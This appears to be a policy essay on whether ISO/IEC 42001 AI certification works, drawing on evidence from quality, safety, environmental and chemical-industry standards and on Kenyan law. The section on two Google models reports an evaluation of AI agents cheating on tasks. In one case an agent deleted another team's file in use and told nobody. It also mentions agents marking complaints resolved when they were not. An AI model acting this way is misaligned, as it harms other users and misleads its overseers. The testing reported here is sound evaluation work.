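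The motive for certification may change as a standard spreads. According to Ferrón-Vílchez, early adopters of ISO 14001 mainly wanted to operate more efficiently, whereas later ones may have cared more about looking legitimate. If AI certification follows the same course, the few hundred firms certified so far will be more serious than the thousands that may come later. One reason to doubt this is that suppliers such as Aventra already promote the AI certificate as a way to win over foreign customers.

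### A certificate sought for show can still change a firm

The same surveys support a more favorable view of certification, because many certified firms seem to have done more than the minimum, though most of them probably wanted to impress somebody too.

Yin and Schmeidler also have evidence that certification can lead to new practices. About 60% of the facilities in their data had no environmental management system until less than a year before they were certified. These facilities gave the certificate more credit for later improvements than facilities that already had a system. Facilities that had been certified for longer also reported more improvement. All of this is self-reported, and the survey did not include facilities that had given up their certificates, but it makes sense that firms starting without a system would have the most to gain.

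Even the lender's borrowed policy could have this effect. The lender had to name somebody as the model's owner, and that person now has a reason to care when borrowers complain. A loan officer who thinks the model is unfair to market traders can point to the impact assessment, where the firm states that it takes unfair refusals seriously. Managers who adopted the policy to satisfy the investor may find it awkward to tell the officer that they never meant it. This depends on someone at the firm wanting to use the documents and being able to risk annoying her boss.

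In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. In a means-ends gap, an organisation faithfully carries out procedures that do little to achieve their stated goal. The certified lender whose biased model passed its audit had a means-ends gap, because its staff followed every procedure but none of the procedures dealt with the bias.

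### Which AI records are hard to fake

ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old this month, and no published study seems to measure how far certified firms follow it in daily work. Measurement is also rare in research on AI accountability generally. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on who answers for harm caused by applications built on language models, and compared the results with laws and standards that include ISO/IEC 42001. They found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring whether the mechanisms work. Many writers also call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it.

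There is some reason to expect ceremonial adoption in AI. Jiang and Bansal (2003), cited by Yin and Schmeidler, found that facilities were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification if they attracted public attention or if outsiders found their environmental impacts hard to understand. AI companies attract much attention, and hardly anyone outside a lender can tell how its model scores people.

An AI policy, a list of responsibilities, a risk register and a statement of applicability are the easiest requirements to meet on paper. A firm can write these documents in one go, and they mostly describe what it intends to do. It can now use a chatbot to draft them all in an afternoon and to fabricate minutes of meetings. Complete paperwork is therefore weaker evidence of effort than it was when the firm had to pay a consultant to prepare it.

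Records that build up as people work are more revealing, especially if software dates them automatically or someone outside the firm has a copy. The table shows what an investor, a large customer or a researcher might look for at the lender.

| Record | If the system exists mainly on paper | If people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident log | Empty, or full of entries from the week before the audit | Entries throughout the year, with causes and remedies |
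| Impact assessments | Staff finish them after launch and rate every risk as low | At least one delayed a launch or changed the model |
| Model changes | One assessment a year, however often engineers retrain the model | A new assessment after each significant change |
| Overruled scores | A rule that loan officers may overrule the model | Figures on how often they do and whether those borrowers repaid |
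| Withdrawn systems | No record of how the firm would decide | A system that managers stopped or restricted, with their reasons |
| Management reviews | Much the same minutes every time | A risk that managers refused to accept, or money for a repair |

Some of these checks need no knowledge of machine learning. Suppose the lender's software history shows that engineers released 12 retrained versions of the scoring model last year, but the file contains only one impact assessment, dated before the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new assessment when something significant changes. Either none of the 12 versions was a significant change, which the lender should be able to explain, or nobody followed the procedure. A visitor could make this comparison in an hour. It matters for AI because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, the system an inspector examines may not be the one running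 a week later.

The complaints line offers a similar check. If the phone bill shows 300 calls to that number in a month but the incident log has no entries, someone should listen to a few recordings. The calls may all have been about forgotten passwords, or staff may never pass complaints on to the people responsible for the model.

No single record proves much, because a small firm with one stable model may never have had reason to withdraw anything, and a careful firm may reject bad ideas before they become systems. The records would also become less reliable once customers started to judge firms by them. Suppliers will stop recording incidents if customers avoid firms with long incident logs, or fill the logs with trivia if customers prefer long ones. Picking a few entries and asking what the firm did about each is a better test.

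A certificate shows none of this and auditors keep their findings confidential, so a customer would need a contract that gives it access to the records. Researchers could start more cheaply by adapting Ferrón-Vílchez's method and asking lenders which of five things they regularly monitor. These could be wrongful refusals, differences between men and women, complaints, overruled scores and changes in the data. They would need to ask uncertified lenders too, because many uncertified manufacturers turned out to be monitoring their pollution.

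## What certification changes in quality, safety and security

The best evidence that certification can improve safety comes from workplaces. American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the safety standard that ISO 45001 replaced, later had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than similar uncertified ones. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, seems to improve a company's growth more than its workers' safety. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effects convincingly.

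### Safe firms get certified

Suppose certified firms have 2 accidents a year for every 100 workers and uncertified firms have 5. A certification body could truthfully advertise that its clients have 60% fewer accidents. But if those clients already had 2 accidents per 100 workers before they applied, certification did not lower their accident rate. Careful firms were more likely to apply, which researchers call a selection effect.

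Researchers can deal with much of this by comparing similar firms over time. They match each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, in the same industry and with a similar accident record, then compare how the two groups' accident rates change. When there are many characteristics to match, they often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics would get certified.

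| Accidents per 100 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Matched uncertified firms | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

In this invented example, accidents fell in both groups, perhaps because everyone bought newer machines. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between the two changes, −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3 accidents per 100 workers. This is a reduction of about 17% from the 1.8 that the certified firms would presumably have had without certification. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

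The method assumes that, without certification, the certified firms would have changed in the same way as their matches. That would be wrong if, for example, a new factory manager replaced the dangerous machines and applied for a certificate in the same year. It would also be wrong if many firms applied after an unusually bad year, since their accident rates would probably have fallen anyway. The Gujarat experiment could rule out such explanations because the researchers assigned auditors at random. Nobody assigned certificates at random in the studies below, so they give weaker evidence of cause and effect.

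### ISO 9001 and the companies that adopt it

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than those that did not. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average annual earnings.

The survival result is probably the most vulnerable to selection. An owner who expects to close within two years is unlikely to spend money on a quality system, yet the company's accounts may still look like those of the certified company it is matched with. The growth results may understate the adopters' advantage, because if the weakest uncertified companies closed and dropped out of the comparison, those that remained were stronger than the original group.

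The safety results are much weaker. Levine and Toffel found that injury rates declined slightly among adopters but total injury costs did not. This can happen if a few serious injuries account for most of the cost. For example, if a company has nine injuries costing $1,000 each and one costing $91,000 in a year, and tidier working practices prevent two of the minor ones, the number of injuries falls by 20% but the cost falls by only 2%. Higher earnings could also have kept costs up, since compensation for lost work usually depends on the worker's wage.

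Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) compared the financial performance of publicly traded American manufacturers certified to the ISO 9000 family from 1987 to 1997 with that of similar uncertified firms. They found that performance improved after certification, although the size and timing of the gain depended on which firms they chose for comparison.

Corbett and colleagues set out two existing explanations for such gains. Certification may improve the work itself, or the standard may be too generic to improve anything but still win customers by signalling good management. Both would raise profits, but only the first would make the product better. This is a serious limitation of financial studies for a country thinking of relying on certificates. The hypothetical phone lender could use its certificate to attract investors and double its lending, and so wrongly refuse twice as many women.

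Reviews of the literature on ISO 9001 are favourable on balance. Başak Manders concluded in her dissertation (summarised by the Rotterdam School of Management, 2015) that the standard brings operational and market benefits in most cases, although individual studies disagree. Most companies gain only in the medium to long term. Manufacturers gain more than service companies, and large companies more than small ones.

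Manders also found that firms in developing countries are likely to make larger operational improvements, which she attributes to the more sophisticated quality management that the standard helps them develop. This is encouraging for countries like Kenya or Peru, but AI start-ups there are usually small and sell services, and small firms and service firms tend to benefit less.

*A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) also reports that most studies find certification improves financial performance. It lists several that found no significant effect on performance, productivity, innovation or market value, and two in which certification may have reduced profits, possibly because it cost more than it brought in.

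Delfino and colleagues surveyed Portuguese firms that had given up their certificates, which gives a rough test of whether certification had been supporting performance. If it had, performance should fall after a firm drops its certificate, but most of the firms reported no such harm. Withdrawal is also common. The latest figures available to the researchers, from about 2015, show some 60,000 firms a year giving up ISO 9001, or about 18% of those due to renew.

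The certificate may never have done much for these firms, many of which had sought it mainly to satisfy outsiders. Or they may have learned good habits and kept them, while saving the cost of the audits. Firms that benefit from a certificate also have less reason to drop it, so those that withdrew aren't typical. The survey is therefore consistent with certification helping many firms but doing little for those that wanted only the certificate.

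### Workplace safety

OHSAS 18001 bears more directly on whether a management standard can protect people. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it specified which processes organisations must have but set no maximum number of accidents. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces.

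Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After allowing for this selection effect with propensity scores and difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

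This is a large effect for a standard that only prescribes processes. The injury data came from a government survey, whereas most of the evidence on ceremonial adoption comes from managers' opinions of their own systems. The 20% average presumably includes some workplaces that adopted the standard ceremonially, in which case the effect was larger at those that took it seriously.

However, employers fill in the injury records themselves, and a certified workplace might come under pressure to keep its numbers low. It might instead start recording minor injuries that it used to ignore, in which case the true improvement was larger than the recorded one. Records of deaths and amputations would be harder to manipulate, but such accidents are rare, so a study would need a great many workplaces to detect a change.

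Financial and safety gains can also go together. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers certified to the standard. Their safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved more than expected without certification. The gains were larger in firms whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step soon disrupts the next. Many AI services are also tightly coupled because one model's output goes straight into another system, so the study gives some reason to hope that an orderly management system would be useful there.

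Results from Iran are less encouraging. Of three companies there certified to OHSAS 18001, only one showed an improvement in safety after certification. Across 66 years of records from those three and three other companies, injuries were not significantly lower in the certified years. Six companies are far too few to rule out a 20% effect, but the American results may not hold everywhere.

Every workplace in the American study by Viswanathan and colleagues was in a country with a safety inspectorate, compulsory rules on machinery and exits, and insurance premiums that often rise with injuries. The researchers measured what a certificate added to these, so their study can't show what a certificate would have done alone. The certification company Bureau Veritas goes too far when it tells customers that the findings apply to safety management systems in general.

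### A large effect on few injuries

Even if certification works, the selection effect also limits how much it can do for a whole country. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 firms of 100 workers each, 100 careful firms have 2 accidents each a year and get certified, while the other 900 have 5 each and don't. The careful firms account for only 200 of the 4,700 accidents a year.

If certification cuts accidents at the careful firms by 20%, it prevents 40 of the 4,700 accidents, or less than 1%. A law that reduced accidents by 5% at all 1,000 firms would prevent 235. Certification would prevent more if large customers pushed the dangerous firms to join, since those firms have more accidents to prevent. But nobody knows whether a firm that joined reluctantly would also improve by 20%.

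If the lenders that seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates already treat applicants fairly, most wrongful loan refusals will continue at lenders that don't seek certification.

### Security, where successes are hard to count

Information security is the field most like AI management. The effect of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on data loss is harder to measure than the effect of safety certification on injuries, because a company may never discover that someone has copied its customer records.

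Certification can make a company look worse. Suppose a certified company suffers 10 break-ins and detects 8 of them because it monitors its network, while an uncertified one suffers 12 and detects 3. The certified company has fewer break-ins but reports more than twice as many. A researcher who relied on reported incidents would conclude that the standard had done harm.

A study of American hospitals gives some indication of what to expect, although it concerns security technology rather than ISO/IEC 27001. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined whether hospitals with more security systems, such as antivirus software and fingerprint access (University of Notre Dame, *MEDICAL HACKS*), had fewer data breaches. The data covered more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and, according to *Better hospital IT security doesn’t mean fewer cyberattacks*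 (Becker's Hospital Review), 938 breaches.

Having more IT security systems was not by itself associated with fewer breaches at hospitals. Angst and colleagues distinguished symbolic adopters from substantive ones, which make security part of how they work, and only the substantive adopters seemed to be better protected. Even for them, the benefits took time to appear, Angst explains in Mendoza College of Business's *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*.

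The distinction rests on indirect evidence. A statistical model sorted the 5,000 hospitals using characteristics such as their age, their size and whether they were run for profit, and nobody observed staff behaviour such as password sharing. Older and smaller hospitals may have had more breaches for reasons unrelated to their attitude to security, such as outdated computers. Still, the result agrees with Aravind and Christmann's finding that only careful implementers of ISO 14001 did better than uncertified facilities.

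This suggests that the number of controls in a company's ISO/IEC 27001 statement of applicability is a poor guide to its security. A company can truthfully list dozens of controls even if nobody reads the alerts, just as a hospital can buy dozens of products and leave their alerts unread.

### Does a safety standard do better than a general one?

| Study | What firms adopted | Sample | What improved | What did not |
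|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001 | Nearly 1,000 companies in California | Survival, sales, jobs and pay; injury rates slightly | Total injury costs |
| Corbett and colleagues | ISO 9000 family | Listed US manufacturers, 1987–1997 | Financial performance | Safety was not part of the study |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | OHSAS 18001 | US workplaces, 1995–2016 | Injuries and illnesses, by 20% | – |
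| Lo and colleagues | OHSAS 18001 | 211 listed US manufacturers | Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability | – |
| Angst and colleagues | Security technology, without a certificate | Over 5,000 US hospitals, 2005–2013 | Protection against breaches, among substantive adopters | Breaches, when hospitals merely had more systems |

OHSAS 18001, a safety standard, did better on injuries than ISO 9001, a quality standard, though the comparison is indirect because the samples, periods and methods differ. This is as one would expect, since managers focus on what auditors check. ISO 9001 auditors ask how a factory deals with defective products, while OHSAS 18001 auditors ask how it deals with accidents.

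ISO/IEC 42001 falls between ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001. Like OHSAS 18001, and unlike ISO 9001, it deals with harm to people. But firms certified to OHSAS 18001 could all count workplace injuries, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers every kind of harm from every kind of AI, from a missed tumour to an unfair rent, so the firms certified to it have no such common measure.

Accidents are also expensive for employers. They stop production, raise insurance premiums and drive away good workers, so managers already have reason to prevent them, and a safety standard helps them do it. A lender has much less to gain from finding the creditworthy women it refuses, particularly if it can't identify them. On this reasoning, AI certification should reduce failures that cost the certified firm money, such as chatbots that promise refunds, more than failures that harm somebody else. None of the studies tested this,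 but it would explain why a standard could be good for business and do little for borrowers.

### What a study of ISO/IEC 42001 could show

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 seems to have begun only in early 2024, so studies published so far can follow certified firms for little more than two and a half years, and most firms for much less. If the standard resembles ISO 9001, whose benefits often took years to appear, a disappointing result in 2026 would be weak evidence against it. A good result might only reflect that careful firms tend to get certified first.

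The small number of certified firms also makes it hard to measure whether certification works. Suppose a researcher compares 300 certified firms with 300 similar uncertified ones, and 30 of the uncertified firms have a serious AI incident in a year. If certification were as effective as OHSAS 18001, 24 of the certified firms would have one. But even if certification had no effect, chance would produce a gap of six or more over 40% of the time, so the researcher could not tell whether the standard had worked.

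Common events are much more informative than rare ones. If each uncertified firm wrongly rejected ten people a year and certified firms again did 20% better, the totals would be 3,000 and 2,400, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But somebody would have to count wrongful rejections the same way at both groups of firms, starting before the first group was certified.

Earlier researchers could rely on records that governments required firms to keep. American employers selected for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey have to report injuries, and since 2009 American hospitals have had to notify the government of large data breaches. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on press reports, so they miss most of what happens at companies that journalists don't follow. Without an AI regulator to collect such figures, a country will find it hard to learn whether certificates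 work.

Researchers without access to firms' internal records could still test for some harms from outside. They could send employers that use AI ranking software pairs of fictitious job applications with the same qualifications but different ages, and see who gets an interview. If they did this before and after some of the software companies were certified, and at the same times tested employers using uncertified competitors' software, they would have a proper comparison. This would be laborious and measure only one kind of harm, but a university could do it in Nairobi or Lima without any new law.

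For the most capable AI models, outsiders already run tests of this kind, though for a different purpose.

### Two models from Google

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a job by itself, for example by running programs and changing files. Cheating, or reward hacking, means satisfying the scoring method without doing the task properly, or completing the task by ignoring a limit the agent should have respected.

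*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and told nobody. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

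Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst result of the 20 models tested.

Google holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but these figures do not show that the standard failed. CEPA names Google Cloud as the holder, whereas Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, so an outsider can't tell from this whether the training or testing of either model was in scope. There is also no useful comparison over time, because the two models differ in much besides their dates and nobody knows how often Google's models would have cheated if the company had never sought a certificate.

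The same results are weak evidence that certification reduces cheating. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both hold certificates, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and its maker, xAI, is not on CEPA's list of certified companies. But this is the selection effect again, because OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people to work on such problems and did so before ISO/IEC 42001 existed. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash also weakens the case for certification.

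The figures do show that a company's certificate is a poor description of its models. Two Google models differed almost eightfold on the same test, yet the company's certificate would be equally valid whichever one it sold. Anthropic's models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 cheating in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. Some of that gap may be chance, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between Google's two models is much too large for chance to explain.

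The test also has limits. Gray Swan writes the scenarios and keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this makes the scenarios harder for others to check. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to some of the same developers. A score averaged over 25 scenarios also doesn't predict how an agent will behave in a particular office.

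A phone lender choosing an agent to answer borrowers' complaints could still learn more from these scores than from Google's certificate, because the scores at least distinguish between the models on offer. It should test the cheaper and the better model on a few hundred of its past complaints and check how many the agent marked as resolved without resolving them.

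## What is missing when no public authority stands behind the standard

Most of the firms in the studies of quality, safety and security worked under regulators that could inspect and punish them. Nobody has tested what an AI standard achieves without that pressure, but research on pollution has examined similar conditions. It suggests that a standard can do some good where the law is weak, provided outsiders can see the harm. It also suggests that an industry's promises achieve little when nobody checks them or punishes those who break them.

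### Pollution under strict and lax law

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the environmental standard ISO 14001 lets each firm set its own targets. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compared its effects in 138 countries from 1991 to 2005. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 14001 certificates was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil. If the same relationship held for large changes, a country that doubled its certificates would emit about 4% less. The study found no significant relationship with water pollution, for which it had data from 72 countries.

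A year later, Potoski and Prakash's *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014) took account of how strict each country's environmental rules were. It covered 159 countries, 73 of which were included in the analysis of water pollution. Certification was associated with lower sulphur dioxide emissions in countries with less stringent regulation, but had no effect on these emissions where regulation was stringent. Water pollution didn't fall in either group.

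The standard reduced air pollution most where the law was least strict, which is about the most encouraging evidence there is for a country like Kenya. Where laws were strict, they had probably already forced firms to make the cheaper cuts, so certification added little.

The water result is less encouraging. Potoski and Prakash argue that firms use certification strategically and concentrate on pollution that people notice. By the same reasoning, AI certification would do more to stop chatbots from insulting customers than to stop models from wrongly refusing loans. Customers share screenshots of the insults, but a refused borrower rarely knows the model was wrong.

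These are national totals, and a country whose factories were seeking certificates may also have been switching from coal to gas. The two papers have the same authors and cover the same years, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. A country with lax environmental law also usually has an environment ministry and some limits on emissions, which is more than Kenya has for AI.

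### What inspectors add

In the United States, where environmental law is fairly strict, joining ISO 14001 seems to have helped firms comply with government regulations. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, found this effect in a study of about 3,700 facilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the cross-country result, because a factory can stop breaching its permit without cutting emissions enough to change the national total. ISO/IEC 42001 could similarly help firms comply with AI laws, but only where such laws exist.

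In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to police themselves. They were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

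Plants with a poor record, which a public authority has most reason to worry about, were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

These findings are in some tension with the cross-country ones. If self-regulation depends on inspectors, ISO 14001 should have done worst where the law was lax. One possible explanation is that foreign buyers did the monitoring instead. Many certified firms in poorer countries sell to such buyers, and Christmann and Taylor found that Chinese firms complied more when customers monitored them. A dirty factory in a country with lax law also has more cheap improvements left to make than an American plant that has been inspected for 20 years.

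Both explanations fit an AI company that sells to European banks better than they fit the hypothetical phone lender. Nobody inspects the lender's model on behalf of its borrowers. The lender might be able to make cheap improvements, such as testing the model separately on market traders, but it has little reason to look for them.

### Responsible Care

The best-known case of self-regulation without penalties is the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

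Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices in six codes, on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and talking to neighbours. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the codes set no level of performance. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in principle meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

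King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record to which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each plant's releases with those they expected from a plant of its size and type.

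The firms that joined were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and dirtier than normal for their line of business. Once in the programme, they improved no faster than non-members. In some of the calculations they appeared to improve more slowly, though this result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully and so looked worse than they were.

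Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. The association could therefore have pointed to a large improvement among its members and called the programme a success. King and Lenox could test such a claim because the law required non-members to report their releases too. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI lending is one of those industries.

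Later research is, if anything, less favourable. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for firms choosing whether to join. Plants whose owners took part had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year over the same period.

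Outside auditors check firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which was not the case under the original Responsible Care programme. The chemical industry added this check in 2005, when it required every participant to get independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents before and after the change at 1,460 American chemical facilities, some in the programme and some not, and finds no statistically significant reduction. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and certification to OHSAS 18001 was associated with fewer workplace injuries. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that adding auditors was enough to fix the programme.

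Self-regulation worked better in American nuclear power. The industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited economic competition between them. It was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute's inspectors could be polite because companies knew that ignoring them might bring in the commission.

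The outside threat may not have to come from the state. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members with either the threat of regulation or the coercive power of non-governmental organisations. Campaigners can put this pressure on a famous chemical company, but a phone-based lender that few people outside its country have heard of would be a harder target, particularly if its customers need the money.

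### One refused loan

Suppose a lender in Kenya has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its model refuses a loan to a market trader who would have repaid it. Kenya has no AI regulator, but it does have a data protection authority and a central bank that licenses phone lenders.

Even without an AI regulator, a loan applicant in Kenya who is refused by an automated system has legal rights. The country's rule on automated decisions covers credit scores, according to CIPIT, a research centre in Nairobi. Under the Data Protection Act, the lender has to tell her in writing that a machine alone made the decision, and she can ask for a person to reconsider it. The constitution forbids both the state and private companies to discriminate, directly or indirectly. CMS also lists the Consumer Protection Act of 2012 as relevant to AI, though the Act is probably more useful against misleading advertising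 than against a refusal.

Each of these rights has a weakness. The rule on automated decisions applies only when the decision is based solely on automated processing, so a lender that has a loan officer click "confirm" on every refusal can argue that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Kenyan courts may find that persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. If the trader gets a human review, the reviewer may look at the same low score and confirm the refusal. To prove indirect discrimination, she would need figures for men and women, which the lender may never have calculated.

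Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner can demand documents and fine firms, and has used these powers against lenders that operate through phone apps. In 2023 the Commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, nearly three million shillings (about $20,000) over threatening messages and calls to people whose contact details it had obtained from others. Bias in a lending model is much harder to prove than harassment, because a threatening message is itself evidence, but a loan refusal doesn't show whether it was a mistake.

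If the lender is certified, it has to give her a way to report the harm, and she can complain to the certification body if it ignores her. It must also have identified that the Data Protection Act applies to it, so it is more likely to have a working procedure for notices and reviews.

Certification could also make the existing authorities more effective. If the Commissioner opened an investigation, the certified lender would have an impact assessment, test reports and a log of complaints to hand over, while the uncertified one might have only the model. But the certificate gives the trader no right to see these documents, and nobody in the certification system can order the lender to give her a loan or compensate her.

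| Function of law | What certification adds | What existing Kenyan law may offer | What nobody offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Procedures that the lender chose to accept | Data protection duties, a ban on discrimination, licence conditions | A specific duty to compare wrongful refusals of men and women |
| Information | Records that the lender can keep private | Access to her own data; documents that the Commissioner demands | Published error rates |
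| Inspection | A yearly audit, announced in advance | Investigations by the Commissioner or the central bank | Officials whose job is to test scoring models |
| Penalties | Suspension or loss of the certificate | Fines for misusing data; loss of the licence | A penalty for a careless model that breaks no existing rule |
| Remedies | A complaints line | Human review; compensation if the lender broke the law | A correction for everyone the model wrongly refused |

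The last gap is probably the largest. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 400 women. If one in 20 asked for a review and every review succeeded, 20 would get their loans and 380 would not. To help the rest, someone would have to make the lender change the model, and the Commissioner or a court could do that only after finding that it broke an existing law.

Kenyans have also gone to court over the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. According to iAfrica, the High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to an urgent petition arguing that this gap threatens rights such as privacy and equality. Such a petition can push a government to act, but judges are poorly placed to write the testing rules.

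Kenya is a fairly favourable case. In a country with no data protection law and no licensing of phone lenders, the third column of the table would be nearly empty, and the certified lender's complaints line might be the trader's only recourse. The standard would then be worth more to her than it is in Kenya.

### Do standards prepare the way for a law?

Standards can arguably help a country prepare for a regulator, which will need people who know how to audit AI, firms that keep records it can inspect, and a text it can cite instead of writing hundreds of pages itself. ISO/IEC 42001 can provide all three before parliament passes any law. Lawmakers can also compare a draft with international texts. Onyango (2026), in *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a policy brief from Strathmore University, compared the Bill with nine global standards and found it strongly aligned with them.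 CEPA expects laws and standards to develop in parallel and jointly determine which AI systems reach the market.

Food safety is a good precedent. In the 1960s, American food companies developed HACCP, a method in which a company identifies the steps where contamination could occur and controls each of them. Some firms used it voluntarily for decades before federal regulators made it compulsory for seafood in 1995 and for meat and poultry in 1996. By then many companies and consultants knew how to write the plans, and inspectors had something definite to examine. Similarly, since February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration has based its quality rules for medical device makers on ISO 13485, an international management standard that many of them already followed.

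In both cases, though, a regulator with inspectors already existed. The deaths of four children from contaminated hamburgers in 1993 probably also influenced the timing of the meat rule more than the readiness of a method did.

Critics argue that voluntary rules let governments and firms claim to have dealt with the problem. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and to prevent or delay effective regulation. The chemical industry's history gives him some support. King and Lenox note that the association behind Responsible Care was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and was still strongly committed to keeping outsiders from intervening.

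Experimental evidence also supports this view. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes by firms. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined.

If only a few dozen Kenyan firms hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certificates should do little to weaken demand for a law. The danger would be greater if most lenders were certified, because voters and officials might then lose interest in a law, even though the uncertified lenders would probably be the ones that most needed regulating. A minister could also present Kenya's national edition of the standard as if it covered everyone, and the experiments didn't test how people respond to that.

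*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of activists, firms and a regulator published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, implies that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. When no regulator is active, firms in the model regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Borrowers who urgently need a loan are unlikely to organise a boycott, so lenders may have less reason to regulate themselves.

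The record of governments that adopted voluntary AI rules doesn't settle the matter either. In 2019 the EU published the guidelines that Metzinger criticised, and five years later it adopted a binding AI Act. Canada issued a voluntary code for generative AI in 2023 as a stopgap until its AI bill became law, but the bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In 2024 Australia published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which drew on ISO/IEC 42001, and proposed to make very similar rules compulsory for high-risk uses. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the compulsory rules and relied mainly on existing laws.

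The Australian case fits the second view best, since Australia kept its voluntary guidance but not the compulsory version. But governments in many countries became warier of regulating AI in 2025, including some with no voluntary standard to point to. Canada's bill failed largely because of an unrelated political crisis.

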